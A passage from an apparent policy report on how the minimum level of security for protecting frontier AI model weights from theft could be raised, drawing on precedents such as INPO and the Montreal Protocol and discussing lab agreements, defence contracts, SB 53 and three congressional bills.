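| Web certificates | Lifetimes of up to 825 days | 398 days from 2020, falling to 47 by 2029 | Browser makers, by rejecting certificates or their issuer | The limit is now 200 days; effect on attacks unknown |
| US nuclear power | Each utility ran its plants in its own way under federal rules | Peer inspections every two years, against standards often stricter than the law | The regulator, the insurer and other chief executives | Significant events per reactor fell from almost 2.5 in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007, partly because of stricter regulation |
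| Chemicals | Each company chose its own practices within the law | Codes of practice for members of the trade association | The association, by expulsion | Members' emissions improved no faster than other companies' |
| Ozone | Growing production of CFCs | Half of 1986 levels, then a complete phase-out | Other members, through limits on trade | Production fell almost to zero |

Four chosen cases can't show how often minimums rise. People study INPO and the Montreal Protocol largely because they worked, while many industry codes that changed nothing get no books. The cases also can't show which condition mattered most, since nuclear power had almost all of them at once. They are more useful for identifying conditions to look for in frontier AI.

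### What frontier AI shares and what it lacks

Browser makers could make issuers shorten certificate lifetimes, and were willing to because the burden fell mostly on issuers and website owners. No gatekeeper requires frontier labs to meet a particular level of weight security. The European Commission comes closest, but the code it relies on sets no common level. Suppliers of chips and data centres also have some power over labs, but labs are their customers, and several suppliers are developers themselves.

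The nuclear and chemical industries both acted after highly visible accidents. A theft of model weights is easier to miss, because the original files stay in place and an intelligence service that took a copy would have good reason to keep it secret. A lab that discovered a theft might also prefer not to announce it. The security reviews reported in December 2026 are a warning, but utilities also had warnings before 1979 and founded INPO only after that year's partial meltdown. Even an accident doesn't guarantee a useful response, as Responsible Care shows.

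A catastrophe caused by one lab's stolen model could bring harsh regulation for all labs, just as Three Mile Island ended orders for plants that had nothing to do with the accident. But labs are closer rivals than the utilities were. Most utilities served separate areas in 1979 and lost nothing by helping each other, while a lab could gain customers and staff from a competitor's embarrassment. Frontier labs also have no joint insurer that sees each member's security grade and sets its premium accordingly. A lab therefore bears part of the risk that careless rivals create but has little say over it.

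Outsiders can read the date on a certificate, and governments collect figures on emissions and CFC production, but neither has a similar measure of how securely a lab stores its model weights. RAND's security levels offer a scale, but a lab's place on it is partly a matter of judgement. A lab can also go years without a known theft because it is secure, lucky or unaware that a theft has happened.

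INPO never made its grades public. It showed them only to the other chief executives and the insurer, and that was enough to put pressure on a weak plant. Labs could do the same without telling attackers anything. They would still have to let inspectors in, though, and inspectors from rival labs would see trade secrets as well as security measures. The National Commission expected oil companies to have the same worry, and thought they would also want assurances about antitrust law. A lab could reduce the problem by using inspectors who don't work for a competitor, but it would lose some of the expertise that made INPO's teams good.

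Technical feasibility is the condition that depends most on which security level labs must meet. Let's Encrypt was already issuing 90-day certificates when the other issuers rejected a limit of about a year, and INPO spread practices that its best plants already used. Both minimums exceeded what most members did, but some had met them. Raising every frontier lab to SL3 would be similar. Reaching SL4 or SL5 would be more like phasing out CFCs. In 1987 producers did not yet have substitutes for every use, and they developed them faster once they knew CFCs had an end date.

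## What could raise the minimum for frontier AI?

A minimum of SL3 would be above what some frontier labs do now, but they could meet it with existing methods. Better agreements and laws can get them to do so. For SL4, and for most uses of SL5, someone also has to finish developing the technology.

### Better-designed agreements

Labs could agree on a security level that rises with what their models can do, for example SL3 for any frontier model and SL4 for one that can automate AI research. A reluctant lab may sign because it won't have to meet SL4 until it has such a model, which it may think is years away. In its first comparison of company policies, from August 2024, METR noted that every policy promised stronger protection of weights as models became more dangerous. So the labs already accept that security should rise with capability, but they lack a common scale.

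*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government write a minimum standard. Within six months, NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish AI hazard levels and the safeguards required at each level. The proposal follows the way American regulators already classify nuclear facilities and biology laboratories.

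Under capability tiers, someone has to decide when a model has crossed a threshold, and a lab that would soon have to meet SL4 has a strong incentive to find that its model falls just short. The thresholds are also hard to define. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated research twice since February 2026 and wrote that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic thinks third parties should decide which developers have to make a case for their models' safety, and whether the case is good enough. A lab would have to consent to this too, but it might accept a third party's judgment more readily than a high fixed level, because the third party would apply the same test to its rivals.

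Capability tiers can also take effect too late. If a lab starts designing an SL4 data centre on the day its model crosses the threshold, it may have to protect that model in the old building for years. An agreement can add dated steps to address this, such as SL3 everywhere by the end of 2027 and orders for tamper-resistant chips six months later. Executives find it easier to make a promise for 2028 than for next month, and suppliers get time to prepare.

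A distant deadline is also easy to postpone. The Pentagon planned to start the second phase of its cybersecurity certification for contractors on 10 November 2026, but suspended it in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Labs could make delay harder by requiring every signatory's consent to postpone a deadline. Any lab could then use the same veto that keeps a first agreement weak to block a delay, at least until another lab withdrew.

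Some labs may hold back because they fear being the only one to pay for stronger security. They could sign a contract that binds no one until every named lab has signed. In the five-lab model, Lab 2 would accept a requirement of 50 if the others met it too, but perhaps only 40 if it wasn't sure they would. The contract lets Lab 2 safely sign at 50, because its signature has no effect if Lab 3 doesn't sign.

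None of the four agreements since 2023 worked this way. The nearest thing is Anthropic's promise to do more if all its closest competitors do, which depends on information about them that it often won't have. A contract triggered by signatures avoids part of that problem because anyone can see who has signed, but checking who has complied would still take inspectors.

Under such a contract, any named lab can block the deal by not signing. The drafters could reduce that power by letting the contract take effect once four of the five have signed. Labs 2 to 5 could then adopt a requirement of 50 without Lab 1, provided all four would accept being bound while Lab 1 was not. The public could also see from the missing signature that Lab 1 had refused, whereas it is usually hard to tell who refused.

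A smaller group of labs can adopt a higher minimum. RAND has outlined four compliance models for AI security, one of which is an industry consortium that certifies compliant firms. Such a consortium could set its standard at SL4 and let labs apply when they are ready. But a lab loses nothing by staying out unless someone rewards certification, for instance a government that buys only from certified firms. And no minimum, voluntary or legal, does much good if a developer it doesn't cover holds comparable weights or publishes them.

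### What antitrust law may allow

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, so labs have to be careful about what they commit to jointly. A published security standard that any developer can meet in its own way probably carries less legal risk, because each company remains free to compete on products and prices. A joint promise to delay training until everyone reaches SL4 looks much more like competitors agreeing to restrict output. A few rich labs would also invite a lawsuit if they wrote a standard that only they could afford and then asked chip makers not to supply anyone else.

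The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, according to Roll Call's coverage of a House AI bill. Two labs could therefore warn each other about a hacking group, but the act would do little to help them agree on a shared minimum, because a promise to adopt SL4 isn't threat information. Objections in Congress to the federal cybersecurity agency helped hold up a long-term renewal of the act. The House bill would extend it through fiscal 2035.

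A lab that doesn't want a strict minimum can cite antitrust risk, sincerely or not. The government could remove that excuse by setting the standard itself, or Congress could exempt security agreements from antitrust law.

### Making strong security cheaper

A lab will accept more security if it costs less, so government help can raise the minimum, but only if it reaches the lab that finds security most expensive. In the earlier two-lab example, Lab Y stopped at a 60% chance of safety and Lab X only matched it. If help cuts Y's cost per unit of effort from 4 to 2, Y will increase its chance of safety to 1 − 2/10, or 80%, and X will match it again. The same help for X would achieve nothing, because X was already willing to do more.

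Nevo proposed a national sprint of two to three years, led by the National Security Council and the White House science office. Like the SL5 Task Force, he wants the means of reaching SL5 to be ready before anyone has to use them.

| What labs need | What the government would do | Agencies Nevo names |
|---|---|---|
| Software with fewer hidden flaws | Share methods for auditing code; develop tools that rewrite weak components | NSA, CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency), DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) |
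| Hardware that resists tampering | Release or license government technology; fund new secure components | National Science Foundation, DARPA and others |
| Better vetting of staff | Develop screening for people with access to sensitive systems | CISA, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
| Warning of state operations | Report on threats to AI systems; speed up security clearances for key staff | Intelligence agencies |
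| Realistic tests | Attack important AI systems every quarter, as a capable state would | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA |
| Secure data centres | Study feasibility, build small pilots, then build full-scale centres | Departments of Defense and Energy |

Labs can't easily buy much of this help. A private employer can't consult intelligence files on a job applicant, and a commercial testing firm can't imitate a state's most advanced operations. Nevo accepts that better vetting may require changes to employment law, and cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent. The government would own the full-scale data centres and run them through partnerships with industry, much as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

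Taxpayers would be paying to protect some of the world's richest companies, though they would also be protecting themselves. A lab could still choose not to use the new tools. Nevo says only that adoption could later be required, rewarded or voluntary. The government could get more for its money by giving threat reports, cleared staff and space in a secure centre only to labs that accept a minimum level of security.

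The sprint is still a proposal. RAND's August 2026 design for running finished models at SL5 does some of the early work on data centres. Nevo argued that each part of his plan was worth doing even without the others.

### Government contracts

A customer can insist on a level of security without asking a lab's rivals to agree. Congress used the government's power as a customer in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1513 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires, and to make contractors follow it. The framework applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host those systems.

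The section is much more specific than the 2023 pledge. The things contractors must protect include model weights, source code, training data and methods. Security must be in proportion to the damage to national security if someone steals the technology or tampers with it. RAND's levels don't cover tampering. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of "national security systems", the legal category for the government's intelligence and military systems. That sounds closer to SL4 or SL5 than to SL3, though the act doesn't use RAND's scale.

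Contract terms also carry penalties. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* reports that the Justice Department reached a steady series of settlements in 2025 with companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms without doing the work to meet them. Freshfields also observed that companies that prepared early gained an advantage over competitors. A reluctant lab would have to weigh the cost of security against the loss of defence contracts, rather than against the mild embarrassment of not signing a pledge.

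The section may protect fewer copies than it seems to. It covers systems the department acquires, so it doesn't clearly cover a lab's newest model, which a thief may want most, before the military has bought it. A lab could also keep a separate, well-guarded copy for the Pentagon and leave the security of its commercial copies unchanged. Although the definition of protected technology arguably includes every copy of the weights, the Secretary has to tailor the rules narrowly to each contractor's technology and tasks, so a lab would have a good argument that they apply only to the military copy.

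Progress since then has been mixed. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explained that the framework should be added to both the defence contract rules and the Pentagon's certification programme for contractors. The programme's next phase was suspended in July, which made the second route uncertain. A Lawfare article argued that the act's security provisions had better prospects than its other AI provisions, because secure AI is one of the few safety aims that the Pentagon and Congress seem to share. The act for fiscal 2027 was still before Congress in early December 2026.

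The requirement could also extend beyond defence. Another of RAND's compliance models is a programme that authorises AI developers for federal use in general. A civilian agency that relies on one lab's model will find it hard to refuse that lab, so the threat of refusal would work best where agencies can switch between suppliers.

### Why insurance is unlikely to help yet

An insurer could charge a careless lab more, as the nuclear utilities' joint insurer did with badly run plants. But a lab has little reason to insure against harm it doesn't expect to pay for, and an insurer that won't have to pay has no reason to inspect the lab. If a terrorist group misuses stolen weights, the victims might struggle to prove where the model came from, and struggle even more to make the lab pay. Clear legal liability for harm done with stolen weights would therefore have to come first. Even then, insurers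 would have to set a price without a record of past thefts.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to disclose how they protect their weights but doesn't set a level of protection. In its July 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called the bill a "light-touch approach" based on transparency. The bill required companies to create, implement and publish a safety and security protocol, but it didn't prescribe a particular standard for the protocol.

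SB 53 applies to companies whether or not they agree to it, but each company still chooses its own security level. Because the law obliges a company to do what it has published, its lawyers have a reason to keep the published commitments modest. A lab operating at SL3 might commit only to SL2 to give itself some margin.

Other governments have taken a similar approach, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found an emerging consensus on making developers write and publish safety frameworks. The federal government could build on this by holding the contents of each developer's framework to minimum standards, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in an August 2026 blueprint (ARI, 2026). Developers could still choose their own methods, but their goals would have to meet those standards.

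In September the group and many others, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged Senate leaders to let the government set binding standards. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they complained that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to", which is the same point as Underdal's law.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI before it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The last row of the table is inferred from the powers each bill would create, except for the incident rule in FRONTIER.

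| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Main power | Evaluations of advanced models, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before a model's release | Government safety standards, with federal evaluators inside the companies |
| Stage | Revised version of a July bill | New bill | Discussion draft |
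| How weight security could come in | As an incident to report; possibly through rules for company frameworks | As a condition of approval | As one of the government's standards |

FRONTIER, at least in its original form, has the clearest link to weights. In the July text, *The FRONTIER Act*, a "critical safety incident" includes any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any theft or modification of them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says that a new under secretary would receive incident reports. A lab that discovered a theft could no longer keep it from the government, but unnoticed thefts would still go unreported.

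The July bill also gave the under secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks. The under secretary might have used that power to make each company name the attackers it plans to stop, or even to require SL3. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the July bill as pending in a House committee. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised version as the least prescriptive of the three proposals.

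MONITOR would give the regulator more power over a reluctant lab by requiring the lab to get approval before releasing a model. But approval at release comes late, because a state can steal the weights as soon as training ends, and a lab may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. For MONITOR to protect those weights, the regulator would have to examine how the lab had stored them from the start.

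SAFE AI deals with that better, because its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), its sponsors promised civil penalties and emergency powers but didn't mention protecting model weights. Hashim and colleagues' comparison doesn't describe a required security level in any of the three. SAFE AI would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, but that probably wouldn't cover a thief who deliberately misuses a stolen model. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

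A federal law can also lower the minimum if it replaces stricter state laws. FRONTIER came from a broader House proposal, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered that act the best federal framework yet, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so a state could require SL4 even if Congress stopped at SL3.

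A smaller step would be to find out how well the labs protect their weights. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a House AI bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the measures that protect model weights. An audit wouldn't raise the minimum by itself, but Congress would then know what level it could realistically demand.

### Do legislators face the same limit?

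No lab can veto a law, so Congress could in principle require all five labs in the bargaining model to meet a level of 50, or even 80. In practice, legislators listen to the companies they regulate. Suppose a committee will pass only what at least three of the five labs accept. Labs 3, 4 and 5 would accept 60, but only two labs would accept 61, so the highest possible requirement is 60 instead of 35. The limit now depends on the middle lab rather than the most reluctant one. This raises the minimum a lot if only one or two labs are holding out, but only a little if nearly all of them dislike strict rules, as nearly all certificate issuers did in 2017.

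The labs have been trying to influence federal law. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for it, according to ARI. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* builds on the White House commitments, the EU code and state laws, which leave the level of weight security to each company. Anthropic also circulated a draft bill among lawmakers, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and feared that it could prevent stronger regulation later. If Hashim is right about the draft, a lab whose own policy recommends strict rules for the whole industry can still ask for mild ones when rules are about to become law.

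Elected officials can also be reluctant to raise the minimum. SB 53 was the narrower bill its sponsor introduced after California's governor vetoed a broader one. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI and cyber defence that rejected a new licensing regime for AI development. MONITOR would create such a regime, so its supporters would probably have to change Trump's mind or find enough votes to override a veto.

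Yet the administration already has some of the power that MONITOR would write into law. According to ARI's August blueprint, the administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models, on criteria it had not specified. Officials who can hold up a release could do so until the lab gives a good account of how it guards the model's weights. They could do this one lab at a time, without a joint agreement or a new statute. But a lab can't plan a data centre around unpublished criteria, and the next administration could drop them.

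### Objections to a high minimum

If Congress required SL5 for all frontier training next year, no lab could comply, so either the training would stop or everyone would learn to ignore the rule. This objection doesn't apply to SL3. For SL5, a rule could require the preparations that labs can make now, such as suitable buildings and orders for better chips, and require the full level only after somebody has shown that it works. It could also require SL5 sooner for the limited government uses that RAND thinks existing technology can support.

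Strict security may favour the largest firms, because many of its costs are no lower for smaller companies. A programme that costs $500 million a year takes 1% of the budget of a lab that spends $50 billion, but 25% of the budget of one that spends $2 billion. Legislators often respond by asking less of small companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors of the July bill described requirements tiered by the size of the developer. Tiering by size makes sense for paperwork, but a small lab's model can be as attractive to thieves as a large lab's. Rules for securing model weights should therefore depend on the model's capabilities. A small lab with a dangerous model could rent space in a shared secure data centre instead of building its own.

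Security also slows research, which could help a less careful rival. In section 1513, Congress requires the Secretary of Defense to weigh slower AI development against the benefits of security. Whether strict security helps a lab stay ahead depends a lot on the size of its lead. Suppose strict security slows a lab by 10%, or about 1.2 months of progress a year, and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 30% to 10%, and that a theft wipes out the lab's lead over a rival state. With a lead of 12 months, the lab avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 12, or 2.4 months, so the security is worth having even if the lab cares only about the race. With a lead of three months, it avoids an expected loss of only 0.6 months, less than the 1.2 months it loses to security, so it would be better off taking the risk.

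Those numbers are invented, and the calculation omits factors on both sides. A state that is short of chips may not be able to make full use of a stolen model, which weakens the case for security. But the calculation also leaves out the harm that criminals or terrorists could do with one, and it holds the slowdown fixed, although cheaper tools of the kind Nevo wants would reduce it.

Companies can also end up working on compliance instead of security. A company that has to show an auditor 200 controls may spend its best engineers' time on documents and still be open to attack through a weakness that nobody listed. Anthropic has stopped writing lists of required controls for future models because it found them too rigid. A rule can avoid much of this by naming the class of attacker a lab must stop and requiring a simulated attack to test the lab. Nevo's quarterly exercises would provide this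 kind of test. A lab could still prepare for the exercise and neglect everything else, so the testers would have to change their methods and arrive without warning.
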